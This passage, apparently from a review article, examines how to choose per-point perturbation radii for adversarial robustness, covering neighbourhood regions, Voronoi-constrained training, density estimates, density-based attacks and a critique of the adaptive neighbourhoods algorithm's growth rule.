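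The real datasets are small, and the differences are often only a few test points. For example, the error rates for immunotherapy correspond to 2, 3 and 5 mistakes out of 27. Ten random inputs are also a weak test of robustness, since a gradient-based attack finds errors that random noise misses.

### Regions that follow the class boundary

A ball extends equally far in every direction, even if another class lies in only one of them. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give each point a region with a shape of its own. Let M be the part of the data distribution where x's label is not the more likely one. The neighbourhood-preserving region of x contains every input that is closer to x than to M:

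V(x) = { z : dist(x, z) < dist(z, M) }

The ball around x whose radius is half the distance from x to M always fits inside V(x) and touches its edge, but V(x) is usually much larger. If the four points in the earlier example are the entire distribution, V(x) for x = (1, 0.9) has an upper edge at height 1.45 and a left edge along a nearly vertical line midway between the pairs. It extends without limit downwards and to the right.

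Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call a classifier astute at a data point if it predicts the correct label everywhere in the point's region. The classifier's astuteness is the probability that it is astute at a random data point. When every region is a ball of the same radius, astuteness equals robust accuracy.

Their Theorem 4 concerns the classifier that follows the Bayes classifier on the data and gives any other input the label of the nearest part of the distribution. On the regions V(x), its astuteness equals the accuracy of the Bayes classifier, and no classifier can do better. It reaches this accuracy because an input in V(x) is nearer to x than to any part of the distribution with a different label, so it gets x's label. Theorem 5 shows that enlarging all the regions lowers this astuteness, although enlarging only some of them may not.

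These regions depend on the true distribution, which a learning method cannot access directly. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri therefore study which methods approach the ideal as the dataset grows. They shrink the regions by keeping only inputs whose distance to x is less than κ times their distance to M, for some κ below 1. A method is neighbourhood consistent if, for every such κ, its astuteness converges to the Bayes classifier's accuracy as the dataset grows.

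In k-nearest-neighbour classification, the k closest training points vote on the label. With n training points, the method converges to the best possible accuracy if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that neighbourhood consistency also requires k to grow faster than log n, and that this condition is sufficient. In their counterexample for slower growth, inputs are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and the probability of a positive label equals the input.

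A rough calculation shows why k must grow faster than log n. The chance that a vote among k noisy labels goes wrong falls exponentially with k, but there are about n/k separate groups of neighbours. Ordinary accuracy can stay high with a few bad groups, but astuteness can't, because one wrong prediction anywhere in a region counts as a failure for the whole region. So k must be large enough to make even one bad group unlikely.

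This condition is much weaker than the one in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017), which shows that when labels are noisy, k-nearest neighbors is not robust with a constant k but is robust with k of order √(dn log n). For CIFAR-10, ignoring constant factors, that k is about 41,000 of the 50,000 training images, while log n is about 11. However, the newer condition applies in the limit as n grows, so it guarantees nothing for a dataset of a given size.

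Kernel classifiers, which take a vote of all training points and give nearer points more weight, are also neighbourhood consistent if the weight falls quickly enough with distance and its range shrinks slowly enough as the training set grows. Histogram classifiers can fail to be neighbourhood consistent because they divide the input space into cells and hold a separate vote in each. A cell without data therefore has no meaningful label, even if it is clearly nearer to one class.

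Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri checked the kernel result on synthetic circles with 20% of the labels flipped, which limits accuracy to 80%. With exponentially falling weights, astuteness approached 80% for κ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, though more slowly for larger κ. With weights that fell too slowly, accuracy converged but astuteness did not. They averaged each measurement over only three trials of 20 test points, and could run the test only because they had designed the distribution.

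### Adversarial training inside Voronoi cells

A similar region can be computed from the training data alone. The Voronoi cell of a training point contains every input that is at least as close to it as to any other training point. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) replaces the ball in adversarial training with this cell. In practice, the method ignores other training points of the same class, so the attack may go anywhere that is nearer to x than to any training point of another class. This region is V(x) with the training set in place of the distribution.

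They argue that balls waste data because real data lie on or near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the input space, and an attack can move a point off the surface in many directions. In their main example, two classes occupy parallel planes 2 units apart, so a good classifier can resist any change smaller than 1.

If an input lies at height ε above one plane, and the nearest training point on that plane is a distance s away measured along the plane, the distance between the two points is √(s² + ε²). A ball of radius 1 around the training point covers the input only if s is less than √(1 − ε²). A nearest-neighbour classifier requires the distance between the two points to be less than 2 − ε, the shortest possible distance from the input to a training point on the other plane. That allows any s up to 2√(1 − ε), which is at least √2 times the limit for the ball.

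If the planes have k dimensions, the number of points needed to cover them is proportional to (1/s)^k. Training on balls therefore needs at least about 2^(k/2) times as many points, in line with the exponential gap that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove. At k = 20, that is a factor of about 1,000. The argument also applies to Chowdhury and Urner's balls, because c = 1/2 gives a radius of exactly 1 when the training points on the two planes are directly opposite each other. The argument assumes that predictions outside the balls are wrong, but a real network may still be right there.

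The training method is a small change to PGD. For each training point x, the program finds the 10 nearest training points in every other class, which makes 90 for a dataset with ten classes. It then follows the gradient, but checks before each step whether the new position would be closer to one of those points than to x. If so, the attack on x stops. Projecting onto the cells is difficult under norms other than the Euclidean one because the cells may not be convex, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that the method worked well without a projection.

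They compared the resulting networks with those of Mądry and colleagues by average accuracy over all perturbation sizes up to a maximum. For planes in a space with 500 more dimensions than the planes, Voronoi training scored 0.92 and ball training scored 0.87.

On MNIST, the two networks were almost equally robust up to 0.3, the radius at which Mądry and colleagues had trained. At 0.4, the Voronoi-trained network kept 76.3% accuracy, while the older network kept 2.6%. Their overall scores were 0.81 and 0.67, respectively. Much of that gap comes from testing the older network beyond its training radius. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained a network for longer on balls of radius 0.4, it scored 0.76. On CIFAR-10, both methods scored 0.29, with Voronoi training less accurate on clean images but more robust to larger changes.

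These results come from only two attacks, FGSM and its basic iterative version, so stronger attacks might lower them. High accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.4 is also a doubtful goal on MNIST, because changes that large can turn one digit into another.

Since a cell can extend very far, *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (2020) limits attacks to inputs that are both in the Voronoi cell and within ε of the data point. On the training data, this removes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because an attack can no longer reach a data point of another class. Wherever the cell extends beyond ε, the limit is again a fixed radius.

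A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier satisfies the Voronoi constraint on its training data without adversarial training. Hagai and Weiss (2024) show in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* that its prediction at a test point cannot change until the perturbation reaches (b − a)/2, where a is the distance to the nearest training point of the correct class and b is the distance to the nearest training point of any other class. For a training point, a is zero, so the bound is b/2, which is Chowdhury and Urner's radius at c = 1/2.

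Hagai and Weiss tested the classifier on 135 two-class problems from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). Its average robust accuracy was higher than that of TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions for original and altered inputs. The classifier also beat almost all of 69 models from RobustBench on perturbations slightly different from those they were trained on.

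### Wrong labels

The other-class distance is a minimum, so a single wrong label can change it for many points. If someone labels one cat as a dog, every correctly labelled cat nearby gets a smaller radius. The mislabelled cat also gets a small radius, which partly limits the damage because its wrong label spreads less far than it would under a large fixed radius.

Identical inputs with different labels are rare in standard image collections. *OCCAM* (2024) reports four duplicate images with different labels among 40,000 from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Such conflicts are more common in tabular data. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 tabular datasets and found near-identical examples with different labels in five. Separating the classes in those five required removing 3% to 32% of the points.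 Most of the conflicts were in datasets with only yes-or-no features, where different people or objects can easily have the same description.

Skipping the closest few neighbours from other classes can reduce the effect of wrong labels. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) allows for b bad labels by using the distance to the (b + 1)st closest example with a different label. The paper uses this distance to judge how plausible a label is when an attacker may have tampered with the training data, but the distance could also set a radius. This method can skip correctly labelled neighbours too, so balls with different labels may overlap even at c = 1/2.

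### The choice of metric and the cost

A radius is meaningful only if the distance used to set it is. In a table with ages in years and incomes in dollars, income would decide nearly every nearest neighbour, so Chowdhury and Urner first rescaled the features of their real datasets to lie between 0 and 1. Pixel distance can also be misleading. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that even when the classes are well separated, an example may be closer to one from another class than to any from its own, which makes the nearest-neighbour prediction wrong even without an attack.

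The radius must also match the norm of the attack. Hagai and Weiss show that a Euclidean guarantee carries over unchanged to any ℓp norm with p ≤ 2, but its radius must be divided by √d for ℓ∞.

A learned distance may reflect the classes better. *OCCAM* finds that images of different classes in Tiny ImageNet are also typically well apart in the features of three neural networks. But an attacker changes pixels, and a small change there can cause a large change in the features. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) quantifies this for a learned distance under which an input moves by at most κ times the Euclidean length of the change (this κ is unrelated to the one above). No change shorter than (b − a)/(2κ) can then alter the 1-nearest-neighbour prediction, with a and b measured by the learned distance. Learning the distance therefore helps only if it increases b − a by a larger factor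 than it increases κ.

Computing the distances takes far less time than adversarial training. For a two-class CIFAR-10 problem, Hagai and Weiss built a search index in 0.34 seconds and then needed about 0.00001 seconds per image, whereas training with TRADES took more than two hours. An exact search compares all pairs, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the dataset's size. Restricted ImageNet, with 257,748 training images at 64 × 64 pixels, requires about a hundred times as much computation as CIFAR-10. The search only has to be run once, because the training data do not change.

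### Gaps in the sample

Even with perfect labels and a sensible metric, a ball at c = 1/2 can cross the true class boundary without overlapping a ball from the other class if the dataset has gaps. Suppose again that the correct label is A below 5 and B above it. One data point is at 3.5, and the nearest B in the dataset is at 9. The other-class distance is 5.5, so the ball reaches 6.25, and every input between 5 and 6.25 gets the wrong label. If someone collects another B at 5.5, the radius drops to 1, and the ball ends at 4.5.

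Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not show how far apart the underlying classes are. They expect that images close to another class may exist but are too rare to appear in the test sets. The measurements may be good enough for predicting test accuracy, but an attacker can construct these rare images.

The distances reported for CIFAR-10 imply that c = 1/2 is much too large for that dataset, since even the smallest ℓ∞ radius would allow changes that mislead people. Reducing the average radius from about 61/255 to the usual 8/255 would require a c of about 0.065, which would make the smallest radius about 3.5/255. The radii would still differ between images, but their overall scale would again come from convention.

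## What the density of nearby data says about a safe radius

Gaps that make the other-class distance too large are more likely where the sampling density is low.

Suppose 99% of the probability in a region around a data point belongs to class A and the other 1% to a small pocket of class B. The probability that 50 independent random samples from the region all miss the pocket is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. For 500 samples, it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. Fifty neighbours with the same label are therefore weak evidence that the region contains only one class.

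If a pocket holds a share q of the local probability, n samples all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Getting this below 5% takes about 3/q samples, which is 300 for a 1% pocket. At 95% confidence, 50 neighbours with the same label rule out a pocket that holds more than about 6% of the local probability, and 500 neighbours lower that limit to 0.6%. A very rare pocket could still lie right next to the data point, because these limits apply only to a pocket's share of the probability.

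The density of nearby data helps to show how far to trust the distance to the nearest point of another class. If two data points are both 5.5 away from the nearest B, but the first has 500 As within that distance and the second has only two, the distance is much better evidence for the first. Sparse data is also a problem in theory. Morris and colleagues expect that extending their finite-sample theorem to unbounded data would mean working in regions where the densities are bounded away from zero.

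### Estimating density from samples

Kernel density estimation places a bump on every data point and adds up the bumps. With n data points, d input values and Gaussian bumps, the estimated density at x is

p̂(x) = 1 / (n (2πh²)^(d/2)) · Σ exp( −‖x − xᵢ‖² / (2h²) )

The bandwidth h sets the width of the bumps. At a distance of 1 from its centre, a bump has 61% of its peak height if h is 1, but only about four millionths if h is 0.2. If h is too small, the estimate consists of spikes at the data points with almost nothing between them. If h is too large, dense clusters blur into the gaps around them, and a sparse region can seem well sampled. The adaptive neighbourhoods algorithm uses a different kernel in its radius rule, the inverse multiquadric, which falls off more slowly.

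The second method measures how far one has to go from x to find k data points. If the k-th nearest is at distance rₖ, a ball of that radius holds about k/n of the probability. Dividing by the ball's volume gives

p̂(x) = k / (n · V · rₖᵈ)

where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The ball expands automatically where data are sparse. The choice of k plays the role of the bandwidth, with a small k giving a noisy estimate and a large k a smooth one.

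Both methods become less accurate as the number of dimensions grows. With the best bandwidth, the mean squared error of a Gaussian kernel estimate of a smooth density falls in proportion to n^(−4/(d+4)). Halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data in one dimension, 11 times as much in ten dimensions and 131,000 times as much in 64. Scott's rule, a common way to choose the bandwidth h, sets it to the standard deviation of the data times n^(−1/(d+4)). For 50,000 samples, this factor is 0.11 in one dimension and 0.996 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10. At 0.996, the bumps are about as wide in each direction as the whole dataset, so the estimate no longer describes a small region.

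The k-th-neighbour formula raises the distance rₖ to the power d, so with 3,072 dimensions, a 1% difference in distance changes the estimated density by a factor of about 2 × 10¹³. The distance itself can still be used to rank points from dense to sparse, but distances tend to be similar in high dimensions, which makes the ranking less reliable.

### Density in a learned feature space

Pixel distance between images can be misleading, so researchers often measure density among a network's features, the numbers it computes in one of its inner layers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, tried kernel density estimation on features, but it worked poorly because the features still had hundreds or thousands of dimensions. They instead used the average distance in feature space from a test image to its five nearest training images.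 Using 10, 100 or 1,000 neighbours gave similar results.

Density measured this way depends on the network as well as the data. A network may stretch one part of the input space and compress another, so a point can be in a sparse region of pixel space and a dense region of feature space.

In *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks*, Jamroż and Kurdziel (2022) reduced up to 2,048 features to 64 dimensions and fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to each class. In residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, the classes split into a low-density and a high-density group. The classes did not split this way in a plain convolutional network.

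### Is a model weaker where data are sparse?

In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on how training data affect robustness. They conclude that high density within classes is associated with high robust accuracy, and that adversarial examples are common in low-density regions. One study they describe, by Shafahi and colleagues, compares MNIST with CIFAR-10. MNIST is denser because its simple digits on plain backgrounds repeat the same pixel values, and classifiers trained on it are more robust. They were still more robust when the researchers enlarged the MNIST images to the size of CIFAR-10 images, so the number of dimensions alone does not explain the difference.

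Density alone is not enough to establish a safe radius. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), some theorems that prove adversarial examples inevitable do not apply if most of a class's probability lies in small regions. A robust classifier may then exist, but only if the regions of different classes are also far enough apart.

Some of the other evidence in the survey is hard to interpret. Naseer and colleagues found that differences in density between classes predict differences in robustness better than the number of samples does. However, they identified low-density classes by finding which ones a small perturbation could push into an error, so their measure of density is also a measure of vulnerability. Pang and colleagues made networks more robust with a loss function that gathers each class's features around a centre, but their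 method also places the centres as far apart as possible, which could explain the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether adversarially trained networks are more vulnerable where training data is sparse. They attacked the networks on correctly classified test images and sorted those images by their feature distance to the training set. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacks tended to succeed more often on images farther from the training data. The result was similar whether the features came from an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one.

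They also compared whole datasets. For each class, they projected the features of the training and test images into a few dimensions, estimated the density of each set with Gaussian kernels, and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two densities, which is zero when they are identical.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Divergence between training and test data | Normalised distance to training data | Attack success |
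|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.423 | 6.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.119 | 0.399 | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.571 | 0.672 | 37.9% |

Across datasets, the divergence rises with the success rate, but Fashion-MNIST and MNIST are in the opposite order when ranked by distance. The radii also differ, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the trend within each dataset, where the model and radius stay the same. That trend is still only a correlation, and unusual images may simply be harder to classify.

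Jamroż and Kurdziel found the reverse relationship between classes. They sorted the training images of CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet into 50 groups by density. For each group, they trained a classifier on all the other images and calculated certified radii for the images in the group. A certified radius is a distance within which, with high probability, no perturbation can change the classifier's prediction. The radii dropped abruptly at the transition from low-density to high-density classes.

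Their explanation is that a high-density class consists of many compact clusters with gaps between them, so a small change can move an image out of its cluster. Images in these classes are on average no closer together than those in low-density classes. The classifiers' ordinary performance fell at the same point, so these classes may also be harder to classify in general. Still, the finding is a good reason not to treat high density in feature space as a sign of safety.

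### Rare training images

An image can also be isolated because it is an unusual member of its class. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, identified such images in CIFAR-100 by their memorisation value, which is the probability that a model classifies an image correctly after training on it, minus the probability after training without it. They called a training image atypical if its value was above 0.15, which applied to about 40% of the training set. They called a test image atypical if its correct classification depended strongly on one of these training images.

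They then used ordinary PGD adversarial training with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Two networks reached robust accuracies of roughly 80% and 100% on the atypical training images. On atypical test images, clean accuracy rose to about 40% during training, but robust accuracy stayed at about 10%. The networks had learned the regions around the atypical training images, but this hardly improved their robustness on other atypical images.

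Adversarial training on the atypical images also made the networks worse at classifying typical ones. A ResNet18 trained without the atypical images had a clean accuracy of 92% and a robust accuracy of 52% on typical test images. Including all of them lowered these to 85% and 44%. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to atypical images that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. Ordinary training on the same images did not cause this drop.

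Benign Adversarial Training reduces the influence of harmful atypical images and keeps the useful ones. Telling them apart matters because a rare image can look statistically identical to a mislabelled one, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that memorising wrong labels lowers robustness.

### Attacks that use density

Zhang and colleagues used their finding to design what they call the blind-spot attack. The attack starts from an image that differs slightly from the training data but that people still recognise and the model still classifies correctly. It then searches for a small perturbation in the usual way. They made these starting images by multiplying every pixel value by a constant α and adding a constant β.

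Setting α = 0.7 and β = 0.15 reduces the contrast of MNIST digits by 30% and turns their black background grey. The adversarially trained network still classified 98.1% of the altered digits correctly, compared with 98.2% of the originals. But attacks succeeded on 99.95% of the altered digits, up from 9.7% of the originals, even though Zhang and colleagues had cut the radius from 0.3 to 0.21 to allow for the lower contrast. On Fashion-MNIST, a 10% reduction in contrast and a slightly lighter background raised the attack success rate from 6.4% to 56%, again at a reduced radius.

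This shows that robustness at the original data points does not extend to nearby valid images. It is less clear that density is the cause. For both datasets, Zhang and colleagues compared the original images with a lower-contrast version and found that the feature distances to the training set hardly differed. Either the lower-contrast images are not in a sparse region or this measure of density cannot detect that they are. Either way, a radius rule based on the same distance would treat the grey digits much like the originals.

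Other attacks use density to choose the direction of a perturbation. They aim for transfer, where an adversarial example made with one model, the surrogate, also fools models the attacker cannot inspect. In *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) reason that different models all do badly on inputs unlike their training data, so moving an image away from the distribution of its class should fool many of them.

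The direction in which density rises fastest is the gradient of the log density, ∇ₓ log p(x|y). Zhu and colleagues fine-tune the surrogate so that the gradient of its own log probability for the correct label matches this direction. They add the following term to the training loss:

E ‖∇ₓ log p_θ(y|x) − ∇ₓ log p(x|y)‖²

The true density p(x|y) is unknown, but integration by parts removes it. Up to a constant, the term equals

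E( ‖∇ₓ log p_θ(y|x)‖² + 2 tr(∇ₓ² log p_θ(y|x)) )

where tr(∇ₓ² …) is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each input value. Only derivatives of the model remain, so the method avoids estimating a density in thousands of dimensions. An ordinary PGD attack on the fine-tuned surrogate then moves images towards lower density.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on 5,000 ImageNet images at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The success rate against VGG19, another convolutional network, was 98.3%, compared with 53.0% for ordinary PGD. Against a vision transformer, a very different kind of network, it was 58.5%, compared with 3.8% for ordinary PGD and 18.8% for the best earlier attack they tested. A separate detector also scored the altered images as less like the training data than images altered by ordinary PGD.

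Lower density may not fully explain the large improvement. The added term also penalises large input gradients, which makes the surrogate smoother, and a smoother surrogate might produce more transferable attacks whatever the density. *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective* smooths the surrogate's activation function to align its attacks with the direction of falling density. It also finds that images that several models misclassify after a little random noise is added yield more transferable adversarial examples. The paper's explanation, that these images lie in low-density regions, is a hypothesis.

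Low density under a particular model's distribution can instead hinder attacks on that model. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) treats adversarial examples as samples from a distribution that depends on the victim model. Examples made for one model transfer poorly to another if they have low density under the second model's distribution.

All these attacks use a fixed radius, and their success does not show that the radius is safe. A targeted version of Zhu and colleagues' attack moves an image towards a chosen class. At a radius of 32/255, used to make the changes visible, they describe a tree frog as semantically changing to corn. A perturbation that follows the data distribution closely enough can change the image's true class as well as the model's prediction.

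### Whether to search more or less widely in sparse regions

This evidence has led to two opposite recommendations for sparse regions. One is to use a larger radius, because models make more mistakes there and attackers will look for them. This assumes that the correct label stays the same over the larger distance. The other is to use a smaller radius, because there are few samples to show where the correct label changes. This assumes that the risk of training on wrong labels outweighs the benefit of finding more errors.

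The grey digits are a reason for searching a larger radius. People still recognise them, so the model's mistakes are real, and a smaller radius around the original digits would make training even less likely to cover them. But Xu and colleagues' experiment suggests that searching harder around a rare image has limited value. Their networks were already robust around most of the rare training images, yet robust accuracy on similar test images stayed at 10%. They kept the radius at 8/255, so they did not test whether a larger one would help.

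Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones provide evidence for a narrower search in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*. For each image, they took its nearest neighbours from another class and found the weighted average of those neighbours that was closest to the image. On CIFAR-10, the smallest Euclidean distance from an image to such an average was 0.578, while half the smallest other-class distance was 1.375. In 5.9% of pairings of an image with another class, the average lay within half the image's own other-class distance, so a ball at c = 1/2 would include it.

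Kienitz and colleagues looked at the closest of these averages and found that most were heavily blurred, with no recognisable object. They conclude that the averages lie in the sparse region between classes, where neither label is right. Test accuracy fell when they added such averages to the training data with the original image's label. When they used the other class's label instead, test accuracy rose on CIFAR-10 but fell on SVHN. Using the original label did raise accuracy on images with Gaussian noise, from 52.1% to 60.0%.

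These results do not mean that every change longer than 0.578 destroys the label. Under the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, changing 340 of the 3,072 values by the full amount exceeds that length, but most such changes do not lead to a blurred average.

The two recommendations partly apply to different regions. The grey digits are unusual but clearly belong to one class, while the blurred averages lie between classes. Both regions contain few samples, so density alone does not distinguish them. The other-class distance helps, but missing samples inflate it. In two dimensions, removing three quarters of the data at random roughly doubles the distance to the nearest remaining point. A radius proportional to the other-class distance therefore tends to be larger in sparse regions, and a rule that reduces the radius at low density would counteract this.

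A smaller radius is most justified near another class, where a wrong label does the most harm. Elsewhere, collecting more varied data is probably better than searching more widely around the few points available, because new samples also show where the true class boundary lies.

Human labels could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers could choose images from dense and sparse regions, matched by their distance to other classes, alter them at several radii, and ask people to classify the results. If people kept the original labels in sparse regions while models made errors, a larger radius would be justified there. If people changed their answers or could not decide, the radius should be smaller. Researchers could also train three networks with the same set of radii, assigning the largest radii to points in sparse regions in the first, to points in dense regions in the second, and to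 random points in the third. Testing all three on altered images whose labels people had checked would show which assignment works best. None of the studies described here made either comparison.

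## The adaptive neighbourhoods algorithm step by step

The adaptive neighbourhoods algorithm starts with a radius of zero around every data point and enlarges the neighbourhoods in rounds. The density of the surrounding data controls how fast each neighbourhood grows, and it stops growing when it meets one from another class. *Adaptive Neighbourhoods for the Discovery of Adversarial Examples* (Morgan, Paiement and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. Morgan describes it in full and tests it on iris flower and solar radio burst data in the doctoral thesis *Strategies to use Prior Knowledge to Improve the Performance of Deep Learning* (2021).

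The algorithm aims to measure how far an attack can move each data point without changing its true class. People can check an altered photograph by looking at it, but they usually can't do this with a table of measurements. If the true class boundary is jagged, even a small change may cross it. The measured distances, or radii, can then replace the fixed limit in an existing attack such as FGSM or PGD.

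Morgan wants neighbourhoods to stay small in sparse regions, although he expects models to make more mistakes there. A few points may suggest a straight boundary with a wide margin, but more data may reveal a much more complicated one. Lindenbaum and colleagues had earlier taken a different approach, generating new data points in sparse regions to find such mistakes.

### The density formula

The algorithm measures density with the inverse multiquadric kernel, which gives each data point a weight that falls with its distance r:

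ϕ(r) = 1 / √(1 + (γr)²)

The constant γ sets the width of the kernel, and a larger γ makes it narrower. The density at a data point xᵢ is the sum of these weights over all data points with the same label:

ρ(xᵢ) = Σ ϕ(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖), over every xⱼ in the class of xᵢ

Points from other classes add nothing to this sum. The point xᵢ itself contributes ϕ(0) = 1, so the density is never below 1.

Morgan chose the inverse multiquadric kernel because it keeps a noticeable value far from its centre. At γr = 3 its weight is 0.32, while a Gaussian, exp(−(γr)²/2), is 0.01. At γr = 10 the inverse multiquadric is still 0.10, and the Gaussian is practically zero.

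A point's weight falls slowly with distance r, roughly as 1/r, so the measure is less local than its purpose requires. If data fill a d-dimensional region evenly, the number of points at distance r grows in proportion to r^(d−1). In two dimensions, distant rings of equal width therefore contribute about equally to the sum. In higher dimensions, more distant shells contribute more, until the class runs out of points. The sum then depends heavily on how close a point is to the middle of its class and less on how well the dataset covers the point's immediate surroundings.

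Unlike an ordinary density estimate, the formula also does not divide by the number of data points. The result is a weighted count of neighbours, which rises as the dataset grows.

### The problem the algorithm approximates

Morgan first states the task as an optimisation problem. The volume of a ball is proportional to εᵢᵈ, where εᵢ is its radius and d the number of input values, and the aim is to make all the volumes as large as possible under two constraints:

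- Balls around points of different classes must not overlap, so εᵢ + εⱼ ≤ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.
- The volume of each ball depends linearly on the density, so εᵢᵈ = α · ρ(xᵢ) − β for some constants α and β.

The thesis writes the overlap constraint as a sum of terms min(‖d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (εᵢ + εⱼ)‖, 0) that must equal zero, where d(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the distance between the points. As printed, the constraint always holds, because the bars make the first quantity nonnegative and the minimum is therefore always zero. Without the bars, each term is negative exactly when two balls overlap, which is presumably the intended meaning.

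For the density constraint, the text describes the linear function as an upper limit on the volume, but the formula sets the two equal. If they are equal, the density alone determines every radius and nothing remains to maximise. Two nearby points of different classes may then be unable to satisfy both constraints. Morgan acknowledges this conflict and relaxes the problem.

With a positive α, the constraint gives larger balls to points in dense regions, as Morgan intends. The effect on the radius shrinks quickly as the number of dimensions d grows, because the radius is proportional to the d-th root of the volume. If β is zero, doubling the density increases the radius by 41% in two dimensions, by 19% in four and by 0.02% in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10.

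### The iterative version

Instead of solving the optimisation problem, the algorithm enlarges the balls in rounds:

1. Set every radius to 0 and the round number n to 1.
2. Go through the data points that are still growing, one at a time. For each point xᵢ, check every point xⱼ of another class. If ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ ≤ εᵢ + εⱼ for any of them, stop growing xᵢ's ball permanently.
3. If there is no contact, calculate the growth step Δεᵢ = exp(−ρ(xᵢ) · n). If the step is 10⁻²⁰ or less, stop growing the ball. Otherwise, add the step to εᵢ.
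4. Increase n by 1 and return to step 2, until every ball has stopped.

Two identical inputs with different labels both keep a radius of zero, because the distance between them is zero and the first check therefore stops either radius from growing.

Growing balls until they meet is an older idea. Morgan compares the procedure to Frank and Hubert's 1996 classifier, which expands a neighbourhood around each training point until it reaches one of another class, then labels a new input according to the neighbourhood it falls in. Morgan added the growth step that depends on density.

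The table shows the algorithm's rounds on the four data points from the earlier examples, with γ = 1 and the points visited from top to bottom. For comparison, it also includes the radii from Chowdhury and Urner's simpler rule, which sets each radius to half the other-class distance.

| Data point | Class | Density | Half the other-class distance | Radius from the iterative algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
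| (−1, 0.9) | lower | 1.447 | 0.1 | 0.235 |
| (−1, 1.1) | upper | 1.415 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (1, 0.9) | lower | 1.447 | 0.55 | 0.308 |
| (1, 2) | upper | 1.415 | 0.55 | 0.321 |

In the first round, the ball around (−1, 0.9) touches no other ball, so its radius grows by exp(−1.447), or 0.235. The neighbouring point at (−1, 1.1) is 0.2 away and already lies inside this ball, so its own radius stays at zero. The radii of the two right-hand points grow to 0.235 and 0.243 in the first round and by another 0.055 and 0.059 in the second. These points are 1.1 apart, and later steps shrink so quickly that their balls never meet.

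The growth rule makes these radii poor on both sides. The left-hand ball is so large that it contains a data point of the other class. The balls on the right leave more than 40% of the distance between the points unused.

### Where the printed rule gives small neighbourhoods

According to Morgan, balls grow more slowly in sparse regions and end up small, but the formula in the thesis produces the reverse. The density appears in the exponent with a minus sign, so a higher density makes every step smaller.

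If a ball never meets one from another class, its steps form a geometric series, and its radius approaches

e^(−ρ) + e^(−2ρ) + e^(−3ρ) + … = 1 / (e^ρ − 1)

The table gives this limit for several densities. The last column shows the effect of replacing ρ in the exponent with 1/ρ, which makes the step exp(−n/ρ).

| Density ρ | First step | Final radius | Share of the radius from the first step | Final radius with 1/ρ in the exponent |
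|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.582 | 63% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.157 | 86% | 1.54 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0068 | 99% | 4.52 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | over 99.9% | 9.51 |

A point with no neighbours of its own class has a density of 1 and gets the largest possible radius, 0.58. Ten such neighbours, each at γr = 1, raise the density to about 8.1 and reduce the radius to 0.0003.

In the earlier comparison, two data points are both 5.5 away from the nearest B, but one has 500 As within that distance and the other has two. The point with 500 should get the larger radius. At γ = 1, however, its density is at least 89 and its first step is below the stopping threshold of 10⁻²⁰, so its radius stays at exactly zero. If there are no other As, the point with two gets a radius between about 0.05 and 0.35, depending on how close those two are.

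The same thing happens to any point with a density above 46.05, because exp(−46.05) is about 10⁻²⁰. An attack cannot change such a point, so adversarial training would treat it as ordinary data.

The kernel is largest at distance zero, so ρ rises with density. The printed rule would match the stated aim only if ρ measured sparsity. The optimisation problem in the same thesis also calls for larger balls at higher density, so the minus sign is more likely a mistake in the formula than a deliberate choice. Using 1/ρ would correct the direction, but the radii would then need some other limit where the nearest point of another class is far away.

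This problem concerns the formula as printed in the thesis. Code that implements a different rule could still produce small neighbourhoods in sparse regions.

The printed behaviour would suit the case for searching more widely in sparse regions, but Morgan argues for the opposite.

### Two close points of different classes

The algorithm checks for contact before a ball grows, but not afterwards. This would do little harm if the steps were tiny, but the first step accounts for at least 63% of the radius a ball can reach without contact.

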